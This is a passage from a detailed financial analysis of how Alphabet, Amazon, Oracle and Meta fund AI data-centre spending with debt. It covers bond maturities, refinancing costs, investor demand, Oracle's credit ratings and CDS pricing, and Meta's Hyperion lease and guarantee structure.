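The remaining $57 billion is in notes whose first maturities fall between 2027 and 2029. One-eighth of the debt from February's dollar sale matures before 2030. If the same share applies to these notes, another $7 billion matures before 2030, bringing the total to about $15 billion, or 15% of Alphabet's debt. If the share is a quarter, the total is 22%.

Amazon publishes its payments by year, but combines principal with interest. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its 2025 accounts, gives the amounts as they stood at the end of that year:

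| Year | Principal and interest due |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.2bn |
| 2027 | $11.3bn |
| 2028 | $6.9bn |
| 2029 | $5.0bn |
| 2030 | $6.4bn |
| Later | $73.5bn |
| Total | $108.2bn |

Amazon's payments due before 2030 come to $28.3 billion. At an average rate of 3.5%, about $8 billion of that would be interest, leaving roughly $20 billion of principal, or 30% of the $68 billion of notes Amazon then had outstanding. Amazon has more to repay soon than Alphabet because it borrowed heavily in earlier years. The notes it sold in 2017, 2021 and 2022 start to mature in 2026 and 2027, according to *Debt*, another section of the same accounts.

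The 30% share of Amazon's notes due before 2030 excludes the $99 billion of bonds it sold in 2026, which have probably lowered the share. If between 10% and 25% of those bonds are due before 2030, the share for all of Amazon's notes is between 18% and 27%.

Amazon will pay more to replace the older notes. The 2021 notes carry coupons between 1.00% and 3.25%. If Amazon refinanced all $20 billion at rates 2.5 percentage points higher, its annual interest bill would rise by $0.5 billion once it had replaced all the notes.

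### Who carries the risk of higher yields

In February Alphabet sold $4 billion of 30-year notes with a coupon of 5.65%. It owes $226 million a year in interest until 2056, whatever happens to Treasury yields. If the market yield on the notes rises by one percentage point, their price falls by about 13%, a paper loss of about $0.5 billion for investors. Investors who hold the notes to maturity still get the full $4 billion back, but they earn 5.65% while new buyers earn 6.65%.

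At the end of June, Alphabet owed $99.4 billion on its notes and estimated that they were worth $94.9 billion. Investors bore the $4.5 billion difference, and long-term yields rose further in August and October. Some of the gap comes from notes Alphabet sold in 2020, which pay 2.25% or less and mature as late as 2060.

This protection cost Alphabet an extra $62 million a year on the $4 billion it borrowed for 30 years, compared with the 4.10% coupon on its five-year notes in the same February sale. Selling five-year notes instead and refinancing them in 2031 for the remaining 25 years would have saved money overall only if the new rate was below about 6.3%, assuming the initial savings earned 5% until then.

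So far the long bond looks like the better choice. The 30-year Treasury yield touched 5.72% on 7 October, and at that level a credit spread of just 0.6 points would have taken the yield on a new 30-year bond past 6.3%. Spreads on AI-related bonds were about 1.15 points in September, according to *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. But the outcome depends on rates in 2031, which nobody knows yet.

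Long bonds let Alphabet avoid refinancing, but they outlast much of its equipment. About 60% of its $247 billion of technical infrastructure, measured at cost, is servers and network equipment, which wears out or becomes obsolete long before a 30-year bond matures. Alphabet will still be paying interest on the 2056 notes after it has replaced those machines several times, so it has to keep earning enough to cover both the old debt and the new equipment.

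### Earnings growth against cash flow

Investors who think this debt is safe usually point to earnings. Brill counts $365 billion of new hyperscaler debt since the end of 2024. Over the same period, the companies' annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) rose by $323 billion, so the new debt is about 1.1 times the new yearly earnings. That is a light load, especially since the debt has to be repaid only once and the earnings, if they last, recur every year.

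Alphabet's interest bill supports this view. In the second quarter it came to $1.64 billion, including $0.36 billion that the company added to the cost of unfinished buildings and equipment instead of deducting from profit. The total was more than four times that of a year earlier, but Alphabet also earned $1.43 billion of interest on its cash and securities, almost nine-tenths of the bill.

However, EBITDA is a poor guide to how much a company must borrow because it leaves out capital spending. Alphabet's free cash flow, which it defines as operating cash flow minus capital spending, was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter and negative $9.1 billion in the third. The company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, which implies operating cash flow of about $42.3 billion. Analysts had expected free cash flow to be close to zero, according to BNN Bloomberg.

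Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about negative $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, which uses data from the fund manager Vanguard, gives analysts' consensus for the five companies' capital spending as $1.08 trillion in 2027 and $1.15 trillion in 2029. Together, the two forecasts imply operating cash flow of about $880 billion in 2027, which would have to grow by about 14% a year to exceed capital spending in 2029. Brill expects EBITDA to grow by 30% a year between 2026 and 2029, so the companies could fall well short of that forecast and still have positive free cash flow by 2029.

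The 2027 figure has much less room for error. If operating cash flow came in 10% below $880 billion while the companies kept spending, the shortfall would grow 44%, from $200 billion to $288 billion. Small disappointments in AI revenue therefore lead to large increases in borrowing, which would come just after lenders had seen the disappointing results.

Group totals also hide differences between companies. The EBITDA figure includes Microsoft, which has sold no bonds in 2026, and Oracle, whose finances are weaker. Brill adds that companies have raised significant further sums through special-purpose vehicles, which the debt figures leave out. Earnings growth is good evidence that Alphabet and Amazon can pay what they owe, but much weaker evidence of how often they will have to return to the bond market before 2029, which depends on buyers.

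### Signs that buyers are tiring

Banks collect orders before they set the price of a new bond, and the ratio of orders to the amount sold is a rough measure of demand.

Amazon's $25 billion bond sale in July drew peak orders of $62 billion, according to Zawya's *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*. Its first sterling sale raised £4.25 billion (KSL's *Amazon will raise $5.8 billion in first sterling bond sale*) and drew more than £12 billion of orders (Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale*, 2026). Investors ordered more than €17 billion of Alphabet's November euro notes (Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, 2026). For comparison, the insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders in September for a $13.5 billion sale to finance an acquisition.

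| Sale | Size | Orders | Orders per unit sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, dollars, July | $25bn | $62bn at peak | 2.5 |
| Amazon, sterling, September | £4.25bn | Over £12bn | 2.8 |
| Alphabet, euros, November | €6bn | Over €17bn | 2.8 |
| Aon, dollars, September | $13.5bn | $65bn | 4.8 |

Buyers still ordered far more AI bonds than were on sale, but demand for Aon's bonds was stronger, partly because Aon rarely sells bonds on that scale, while Alphabet and Amazon do so repeatedly.

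Order books can also overstate demand. Early orders for Alphabet's Hong Kong dollar bonds passed HK$24 billion, three times the HK$8 billion minimum the company was considering, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). The banks managing the sale placed HK$12.78 billion of those orders. Without them, orders were 1.4 times the minimum. Excluding the managing banks' orders for the Singapore dollar bonds lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.1. The sale still went well. Judging by the prices in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026), the final yields on the Hong Kong dollar bonds were 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points below the first guidance.

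A new-issue concession is the extra yield a company offers on new bonds, above the yield on its existing ones, to attract buyers. Early in 2026 Alphabet and Meta paid concessions of 10 to 15 basis points, according to a Janus Henderson analysis that Gerut cites. By August the bank BNY described Alphabet's concession as large. 李's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Alphabet told investors the August sale would be its last in the American market that year. The promise was meant to reassure buyers who feared that another sale would soon push down the price of the bonds they had just bought.

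Those fears had some basis. Spreads on about two-thirds of new American investment-grade bonds narrow in the first few days of trading, according to 李, but the spread on Amazon's 10-year notes widened by as much as 7 basis points after the July sale.

By September, AI-related issuers were paying spreads of about 115 basis points, compared with an average of 78 for the whole investment-grade market. On $100 billion of bonds, the difference adds about $370 million a year in interest. Fund managers told Reuters they weren't worried about defaults. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said Alphabet's bonds trade at wider spreads than those of similarly rated companies because investors expect it to keep borrowing. Goldman Sachs forecasts $420 billion of hyperscaler bond sales in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026. If the premium is due to the volume of bonds being sold, it should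 shrink once the companies borrow less, which Brill thinks could begin in 2028.

Very long bonds have offered little extra yield. In February, Alphabet's 30-year coupon was 0.85 percentage points higher than its 10-year coupon. The same gap for Treasury bonds was 0.65 points in early December, so investors were getting perhaps 0.2 points for taking 20 more years of Alphabet's credit risk. Kevin SigRist, chief investment officer of North Carolina's $143 billion pension system, told Gerut in March that the fund held less of this debt than the benchmark index because spreads were so tight. Karoui found that the extra yield had grown by late May.

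Limits on how much of one company's debt a fund may hold could matter more than price, because a fund at its limit can't buy more at any yield. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions are close to these limits when they count a technology company's own bonds together with the debt of data-centre vehicles it backs. Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes* reports that Amazon made up 1.4% of the $7.5 trillion Bloomberg US Corporate Index in August, or about $105 billion. If every buyer held Amazon at its index weight and had a limit of 2%, together they could buy only about $45 billion more of its dollar bonds, less than the $63 billion Amazon sold in 2026. Real limits vary, and many funds hold less than the index weight, so the market has more room than that. Still, such limits help to explain why Alphabet and Amazon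 have been selling bonds in so many currencies.

The strain hasn't reached other borrowers. Overall investment-grade spreads were still in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November, according to Brill, and yields were higher than they had been for about 80% of the past decade. Those yields attract investors who care more about total income than the spread.

### Microsoft stays out of the bond market

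By Brill's count of 30 November, Microsoft was the only one of the five hyperscalers that had issued no debt in 2026. Its operating cash flow was expected to cover its capital spending comfortably, so it had less need to borrow.

Staying out of the bond market has kept Microsoft's interest bill down and left it room to borrow later. A fund that has reached its limit on Amazon's bonds may still be able to buy a large amount of Microsoft's. But Microsoft has not locked in a rate. If its spending outgrows its cash flow in 2027, it will pay that year's yields on everything it borrows to cover the gap, while Alphabet will still be paying an average of 4.80% on the dollar notes it sold in February.

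### What high yields would change

The direct cost of higher rates would be modest for Alphabet. If it sold another $100 billion of bonds in 2027 at rates 1.3 points above those of February 2026, roughly the rise in the 10-year Treasury yield between February and October, it would pay an extra $1.3 billion a year in interest. That is less than 1% of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter pace. Higher short-term rates would also raise the income on its cash, which was $126.8 billion at the end of 2025.

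Higher yields could slow construction at the margin, since a data centre that earns 7% a year is much less attractive to a company borrowing at 6.5% than to one borrowing at 4.8%. But Alphabet has already signed contracts for much of what it plans to buy. At the end of June it had $707 billion of fixed or guaranteed commitments, most of them under supply agreements that it expects to complete by 2030. Spread evenly over four and a half years, that is about $157 billion a year, close to all of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate of about $169 billion a year. Unless its suppliers agreed to new terms, Alphabet could slow only the projects it hasn't yet contracted for. These purchases require far more cash before 2030 than the roughly $15 billion of debt that falls due.

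A cash shortage would affect shareholders before lenders, because a company can stop buying back its own shares without breaking any contract, and it can also sell new ones. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June, slightly more than all the bonds it sold in the first nine months of the year. Meta announced plans in October for share offerings of about $97.5 billion. New shares have no maturity date and no fixed interest, so they reduce refinancing risk, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

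Higher yields would have little effect on either company's ability to repay the bonds that mature before 2030. Alphabet has $15 billion of these bonds, equal to about five weeks of its operating cash flow. On the notes Amazon had outstanding at the end of 2025, the most it owes in any year before 2030 is $11.3 billion in principal and interest, in 2027. That is less than half of what it raised in one bond sale in July.

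## Oracle: heavy borrowing with a lower credit rating

Oracle pays far more to borrow than Alphabet or Amazon. Its older business is selling database and office software to companies. It now also rents computing power to AI developers, and building that capacity costs more than the software brings in. In November 2026 Oracle sold $10 billion of notes with coupons from 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The dollar notes Alphabet sold in the first half of the year carry an average coupon of 4.80%. Treasury yields rose between the sales, but most of the difference is credit spread.

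### How the debt grew

Oracle was a large borrower before the AI boom, mainly because it had bought other companies and its own shares with borrowed money. It owed $92.6 billion at the end of May 2025 and $129.5 billion a year later. Over that year, its operating cash flow was $32.0 billion and its capital spending was $55.7 billion.

In February 2026 Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity, and it raised $30 billion of that within days. By July, Bloomberg's index of American investment-grade corporate bonds included about $117 billion of Oracle's debt. *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* (赵), a Chinese-language report, ranks Oracle as the index's largest non-financial issuer, while *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) ranks it second.

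Oracle (2026) reported $125.3 billion of borrowings and $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August. During that quarter, it repaid $4.2 billion of debt and sold $20 billion of new shares. The November notes bring total borrowings back to about $135 billion, unless Oracle has repaid more since.

| | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $4.3bn | $6.7bn |
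| Interest expense | $0.9bn | $1.4bn |
| Interest coverage | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Operating cash flow | $8.1bn | $23.1bn |
| Part of that from large customer prepayments | None | $11.4bn |
| Capital spending | $8.5bn | $28.5bn |
| Free cash flow | -$0.4bn | -$5.4bn |

Oracle's interest coverage held steady because operating income grew as fast as the interest bill, but its cash flow is less reassuring. Almost half of the latest quarter's operating cash flow came from customers who paid in advance for computing power. Without these prepayments, free cash flow for the quarter would have been negative $16.8 billion. Oracle's accounts describe the prepayments as having a "significant financing component", which means they work partly as loans from the customers. Oracle must still deliver the computing power, and it will not collect that cash again.

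### When the debt falls due

Oracle has to repay $7.6 billion in the year to August 2027, or 6% of what it owed at the start of that year. The other $117.7 billion is due later. The November notes don't increase the amount due in that year, since they mature between 2029 and 2046, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价* (2026).

Oracle's annual interest bill is about 4.5% of its debt, because many of its older notes date from a time of lower rates. If $7.6 billion fell due every year and Oracle replaced it at 8%, its interest bill would grow by about $0.27 billion each year and be $1.3 billion higher after five years. That is about 5% of its operating income at the latest quarter's pace, so Oracle could afford to replace its old debt even at current rates. But it also needs to borrow a great deal more, and it pays current rates on all of that.

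### The OpenAI contract

Customers have signed contracts for far more computing power than Oracle has yet supplied. Oracle put this backlog, known in accounting as remaining performance obligations, at $638 billion at the end of May, and it reached $664 billion by the end of August. OpenAI accounts for roughly half, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Fitch also named xAI and Meta as major customers, as reported in Investing.com's *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025). Spread over five years, OpenAI's half of the May figure would come to about $64 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

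Oracle has to commit its own money before it collects any from these customers. Ranganathan reports in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* that by June it had signed about $260 billion of data-centre leases, some of them starting in 2027. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, while the customer contracts run for up to five years. If the leases average 17 years and the rent is level, Oracle will owe about $15 billion a year, and about $184 billion will fall due after a five-year customer contract has ended. Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst who covers Oracle, called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk".

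OpenAI spends more cash than it earns, so its payments to Oracle depend partly on investors continuing to fund it. If they pulled back and OpenAI could pay only four-fifths of that $64 billion, Oracle would lose about $13 billion a year, more than twice its current interest bill, and would still owe the rent and the bonds. Oracle's lenders therefore depend on OpenAI's ability to raise money, although they have no claim on OpenAI.

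Investors already treat Oracle's fortunes as tied to OpenAI's. On 4 December, reports emerged that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

The harm to Oracle would depend on why OpenAI fell short. If OpenAI's users moved to a rival, the rival would need more computing power and might rent Oracle's, but if demand for AI weakened generally, few companies would want the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity for their own services, but S&P thinks Oracle largely lacks this option. In its annual report to regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), Oracle warns that it might not be able to re-let or repurpose unused capacity on acceptable terms, and that some customers may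 be highly leveraged.

### Ratings and the levels that would trigger a cut

Rating agencies judge Oracle mainly by its leverage, which is debt divided by EBITDA. Based on its reported numbers, the ratio was about 4.3 in May, compared with less than 1 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each agency adjusts debt and earnings in its own way, and S&P's estimate for the same month was 3.6.

In 2025 S&P raised its leverage threshold for downgrading Oracle from 3.5 to 4, reasoning that the company had to spend before the revenue arrived. Oracle's plans then pushed its expected leverage above the new threshold. According to PPC Land, S&P was forecasting by July 2026 that leverage would be in the middle of the 4-to-5 range in fiscal 2027 (the year to May 2027), with a free cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion, up from $24 billion in its previous forecast. S&P cut the rating from BBB to BBB-,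 with a stable outlook (Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026)).

| Agency | Rating | Steps above high yield | Outlook | What could lead to a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | 1 | Stable | Leverage that stays above 4.5 |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Stable in October 2025 | Leverage that stays above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included |
| Moody's | Baa2 | 2 | Negative | AI spending, uncertain funding, reliance on OpenAI |

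Chang expects the ratio to peak at 4.4 in the next two fiscal years. If Oracle's debt matched the forecast but its EBITDA came in 3% lower, the ratio would pass 4.5. S&P would downgrade Oracle only if the ratio stayed above that level, so a single weak quarter would probably not cause a downgrade. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argues that the agency has already been too generous.

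Moody's affirmed Oracle's rating on 2 November, noting that leverage was above 4 and that free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative $35 billion (东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026)). Oracle's own figures for those months come to negative $28.7 billion. Moody's normally subtracts dividends too, and Oracle pays about $6 billion a year in dividends, which would explain most of the gap.

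Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, said in the summer that a second agency might move Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating by the end of 2026. The ratings listed in 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) suggest that neither Fitch nor Moody's had done so when Oracle sold its November notes.

### What a fall to high yield would do

Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to high yield a "fallen angel". The drop matters because many bond buyers follow rules about ratings. Index funds have to sell bonds that leave their index, some pension funds can hold only investment-grade debt, and American insurers must keep more capital against high-yield bonds.

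One more cut by S&P, to BB+, would not by itself remove Oracle from Bloomberg's main investment-grade index. Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, which would still be BBB. Oracle would leave the index only if Fitch or Moody's also lowered its rating by two steps. But some investors base their own rules on the lowest rating, and they would have to act on S&P's cut alone.

If Oracle did leave the index, its $117 billion of bonds would need new owners. The American high-yield market is roughly a fifth the size of the investment-grade one, so Oracle would immediately make up about 7% of it. High-yield funds also cap their holdings of any one company, so many could not buy Oracle's bonds in proportion to their share of the market. The bonds' price would have to fall until hedge funds and other flexible buyers bought the rest.

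Part of that fall has already happened. Oracle's bonds were yielding 7% to 8% by early August, a range investors usually associate with high-yield debt, and the 2031 bonds now yield more than that. Investors who expect a downgrade to force them to sell often sell early, so fewer are left to sell when the downgrade comes.

A downgrade can also raise interest on debt that Oracle already has. The rate on its $10 billion revolving credit line, which it can draw and repay as needed, depends on its credit rating. So do the terms of $14 billion of debt on a Michigan campus that a developer is building for it. Bonds with such clauses usually add about a quarter of a percentage point to the interest rate for each step an agency lowers the rating below investment grade. If all of Oracle's August borrowings carried such a clause, one such step by one agency would add $0.3 billion a year in interest.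 The actual increase would be smaller, and Oracle could pay it.

Losing easy access to new money would hurt Oracle more. An investment-grade company can sell $10 billion or $25 billion of bonds in a day, but high-yield sales are usually much smaller. Oracle also sells commercial paper, a form of debt that matures within months and whose buyers are especially strict about ratings. High-yield borrowers often get around these limits by pledging assets. Oracle would find that harder because, as David Gonzales of Moody's points out, it can't sell or pledge the data centres it leases.

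A downgrade would be most dangerous in a year when Oracle was still spending far more than it earned. If Oracle had slowed construction by then, it would need to raise only enough to repay the few billion dollars of debt maturing that year, which the high-yield market could supply.

### Reading the credit default swap price

In a credit default swap (CDS), the seller covers the loss if a named company defaults, and the buyer pays a yearly premium set in basis points of the debt covered. On 4 December, five-year protection on Oracle was priced at a record 384.87 basis points, so covering $10 million of its debt cost $384,870 a year.

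Oracle's CDS spread was below 100 basis points for most of 2025 and climbed late in the year as the company's borrowing plans grew. It reached 198 on 27 March 2026 and passed that level again in July, after the S&P downgrade. By early August it had reached 215, while spreads for the other hyperscalers were about 80. It then rose another 170 basis points in four months.

Analysts estimate the probability of default by dividing the price by the share of the debt that lenders would lose, which they commonly assume is 60%. For Oracle, 3.85% divided by 0.6 gives 6.4% a year, or about 28% over five years. The same calculation for the other hyperscalers in August gives about 6.5%. Historically, only a few per cent of companies rated BBB- have defaulted within five years.

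The 28% probability is almost certainly too high, because the premium covers more than expected losses. Sellers of protection also want to be paid for taking a large and uncertain risk, and many buyers have reasons to pay more that have little to do with Oracle's financial health. For instance, banks that lend to Oracle and to the developers of its sites buy protection to stay within their internal limits. Other investors use the contract to bet against AI spending in general, or against OpenAI, whose shares don't trade on an exchange. 赵's headline calls Oracle's CDS a weathervane for AI. If demand from these banks and investors added 100 basis points to the price, the implied five-year probability would fall to about 22%.

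Bond yields are a check on this argument, because bond buyers have no lending limits to manage. Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% on the day of the CDS record. Measured against early December's Treasury yields, that was a spread of 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points, only 15 to 35 basis points below the CDS price. Hedging may have raised both the CDS price and the bond spread, because traders who sell expensive protection often sell the bonds too. But it is hard to dismiss the CDS price as a side effect of banks' hedging when investors who lend to Oracle directly ask for almost the same compensation.

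The spread matters more for refinancing than the probability does. A lender who can buy Oracle's existing bonds at a yield of 8.47% has no reason to accept much less on new ones of the same maturity, so Oracle would have to pay about that rate whether or not the market is right about the risk.

### The case for Oracle

Oracle says customers are paying for much of its expansion. In March it told investors that for most of its recent large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips or supply chips they have bought themselves. It expects to spend up to $95 billion on capital investment in fiscal 2027 and to get up to $25 billion back from customers. When it signed another $30 billion of AI contracts in the summer, it said they would not change how much capital it needed to raise.

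Oracle takes less risk when customers supply their own chips, because it would not owe money on those chips if a customer went bankrupt. It would still owe many years of rent on the building under its lease.

Supporters also point to Oracle's older software support business, which brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026, more than three times Oracle's current annual interest bill. That revenue hardly changes from year to year. Cloud infrastructure revenue is growing much faster, by 121% in the quarter to August. In April, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) of the research firm CreditSights upgraded their recommendation on Oracle's debt in *Oracle April 2026 Forecasts*, citing favourable developments and attractive spreads, though they described the OpenAI risk as "binary". Spreads have widened a lot since then, so investors who bought on that advice have probably lost money on paper. David Brown of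 the fund manager Neuberger Berman, which owns the bonds, said in August that Oracle was committed to keeping its investment-grade ratings.

The best evidence for that commitment is that Oracle has raised money by selling stock. It sold $5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares, then $20 billion of ordinary shares over the summer and another $10 billion in November. The sales were costly for shareholders, with the November shares sold at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price. Brad Briner, who chairs the body that invests North Carolina's public pension money, explained why bondholders are still uneasy: "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside."

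Oracle says its cash and the November sales will last until the expansion pays for itself in fiscal 2029. S&P's deficit forecast allows a rough test of that claim for the first year of the period.

| Fiscal 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the end of May 2026 | $31.3bn |
| Proceeds of the two sales of ordinary shares | +$29.8bn |
| November notes | +$10.0bn |
| Free cash flow, S&P forecast | -$42.0bn |
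| Dividends, at the latest quarter's rate | -$6.3bn |
| Debt due within the year | -$7.2bn |
| Cash at the end of May 2027 | $15.6bn |

Oracle can therefore get through fiscal 2027 without borrowing again. Fiscal 2028 looks much tighter, because if dividends and maturing debt again took about $14 billion, almost nothing would remain to cover another deficit. To avoid borrowing, Oracle would have to improve its free cash flow from negative $42 billion to about zero in a single year. Chang expects cash flow to stay negative. S&P made its forecast before Oracle announced new spending plans on 28 October, and Moody's thinks the whole programme, including chips and leases, could cost more than $500 billion.

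Larger customer prepayments or slower building could close the gap. Otherwise Oracle will have to sell more bonds or shares in 2027 or 2028. In February it said it did not expect to sell any bonds in 2026 beyond its $50 billion plan, but it completed that plan over the summer and then sold more notes in November.

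## Meta's Hyperion data centre: debt held by a separate company and supported by a lease

Oracle's bonds are on its own balance sheet, but Meta arranged for a separate company to borrow $27.3 billion in October 2025 to fund Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent the campus once it opens. The separate company will repay the principal gradually out of the rent, so it will not have to refinance the bonds when they mature in 2049. Bondholders depend on Meta's lease, which Meta can end every four years, and on its promise to make up any shortfall if it does.

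### The joint venture and its bonds

Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, own the campus through a joint venture. Meta (2025) announced that Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and that each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs. The budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not chips. At the start, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and Meta, which had already begun building, received about $3 billion.

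The borrower is Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side of the venture. S&P rated its bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating, and put the size of the campus at 2.064 gigawatts (S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025)). According to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025), BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, which only S&P had rated, in what was then the largest private debt offering ever.

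The bonds pay a fixed 6.58%, which was 2.25 percentage points more than Treasuries yielded when the bonds were sold. Later that month Meta sold its own 10-year bonds at 0.78 points over Treasuries (The DESK's *Origination*) and 30-year bonds at 0.98 points over. Lending to Meta's project therefore earned investors about 1.3 to 1.5 points more than lending to Meta directly.

The bonds raised $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's 80% share of the development costs, which is about $21.6 billion. Most of the difference is probably to cover interest before the campus earns any rent, which comes to $5.4 billion over three years. Blue Owl's funds have probably put little of their own money behind the debt, and bondholders rely on Meta far more than on an equity cushion.

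### Meta's lease and guarantee

Meta's leases have an initial term of four years, with options to extend. Hyperscalers usually sign for at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. The short term gives Meta flexibility and keeps its reported liabilities small, because a tenant normally records only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay.

To make up for the short lease, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves in that time and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the venture the difference in cash, up to a cap. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

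Meta also took on much of the construction risk. It must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits that it recovers gradually, according to *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23 that draws on S&P's analysis. Meta pays for cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget, so the venture bears roughly the first $1.4 billion.

Meta (2026) gave more detail on the timing of a later venture in El Paso, Texas. Its leases there run for four years with four options to extend, for a total of up to 20 years, and the guarantee again covers the first 16. The El Paso campus should start to open in 2028, and its bonds mature in 2048. If Hyperion follows the same pattern, its bonds' 2049 maturity implies leases that begin in 2029, with renewal decisions in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. Bisnow expects construction to continue through 2030, so the leases on some buildings may start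 later.

### Where the cash goes

If Beignet makes equal annual payments over 20 years at 6.58%, it would pay bondholders about $2.5 billion a year. The real schedule may differ, but the debt would fall roughly as follows.

| Year | What happens | Debt outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Leases begin | $27.3bn |
| 2033 | Meta renews or leaves | $24.2bn |
| 2037 | Meta renews or leaves | $20.3bn |
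| 2041 | Meta renews or leaves | $15.1bn |
| 2045 | Last renewal; guarantee ends | $8.5bn |
| 2049 | Last lease term ends | Nothing |

If Meta renews the lease in 2037, it commits to four more years of rent. About $10 billion of that goes to bondholders, and the debt falls to $15.1 billion by 2041. Meta pays more than $10 billion in total because the rent must also give the venture's owners a return, but it gets some of the rent back as a 20% owner.

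If Meta leaves in 2037, the owners sell the campus. The proceeds go first to bondholders and then to Blue Owl's funds, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, which the environmental law group filed in Louisiana. The price depends on what another tenant would pay. For example, if a new tenant offered $1.7 billion a year after running costs and the buyer wanted an 8% annual return, the campus would sell for about $21.3 billion. That would repay the $20.3 billion of debt and leave $1.0 billion for the owners, and Meta would owe nothing.

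High long-term interest rates can change this outcome even though the bonds carry a fixed rate, because a buyer who has to pay more to borrow will want a higher return. At a 9% return, the same rent supports a price of only $18.9 billion, and Meta has to pay the remaining $1.4 billion of the debt.

The guarantee costs Meta far more if demand for AI has collapsed. If the best offer for the campus is $8 billion, Meta pays $12.3 billion. Bondholders still get $20.3 billion, and the owners get nothing from the sale.

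These examples assume that the guarantee covers exactly the outstanding debt. In El Paso, the guaranteed value, or threshold, starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the $12.55 billion of bonds, and declines over time. Meta would pay at most the difference between the threshold and the campus's fair value. Bondholders are fully covered only if the threshold falls no faster than the debt and the fair value used in the calculation is no higher than the price a buyer will pay.

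Earthjustice expects Meta's guarantee for Hyperion to cover what bondholders are owed and to return Blue Owl's investment with a profit. Meta describes the guarantee as a capped payment that it would owe only "if certain conditions are met". Both descriptions can be right if the cap is high enough, but a lower cap would reduce Blue Owl's profit first.

### Who carries the risk at each date

Beignet's bonds amortise, so it does not have to raise the full $27.3 billion in 2049 against 20-year-old buildings, as it would have with a bullet bond. The uncertainty comes in each renewal year, when Meta chooses whether to pay for another four years or pay to leave.

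Until 2045, Meta must either keep paying rent under the lease or make up a shortfall under the guarantee, subject to the guarantee's cap and conditions. If Meta renews the lease in 2045, the guarantee ends, but the rent for the new term is enough to repay the last $8.5 billion of debt.

| Period | Main risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campus opens | Delay and cost overruns | The venture for small overruns, Meta for most of the rest |
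| 2029 to 2045 | Meta leaves and the campus has lost value | Meta up to the cap, then Blue Owl's funds, then bondholders |
| 2045 to 2049 | The campus has lost value during the last term | Meta, which owes the rent anyway |
| After 2049 | The campus has no tenant | The owners, who have no bonds left to repay |

Bondholders bear the risk that Meta cannot pay. In that case both the lease and the guarantee would fail, and bondholders would be left with a claim on a campus that few other companies could fill. Earthjustice says that Laidley, the company that owns the campus, is the only party to the power contract with the local utility. If the campus stood empty, Laidley would have no income to pay the utility.

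The bonds pay for buildings and power equipment, and for the first 16 years Meta's guarantee covers most of any loss in the value of these assets. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) instead points to a mismatch between bonds that run to 2049 and chips that are useful for three to five years, and describes Meta's partner as carrying the residual value risk. The life of the chips still matters because Meta will probably need a new generation of them about once per lease term, so each renewal will also be a decision about whether to buy more.

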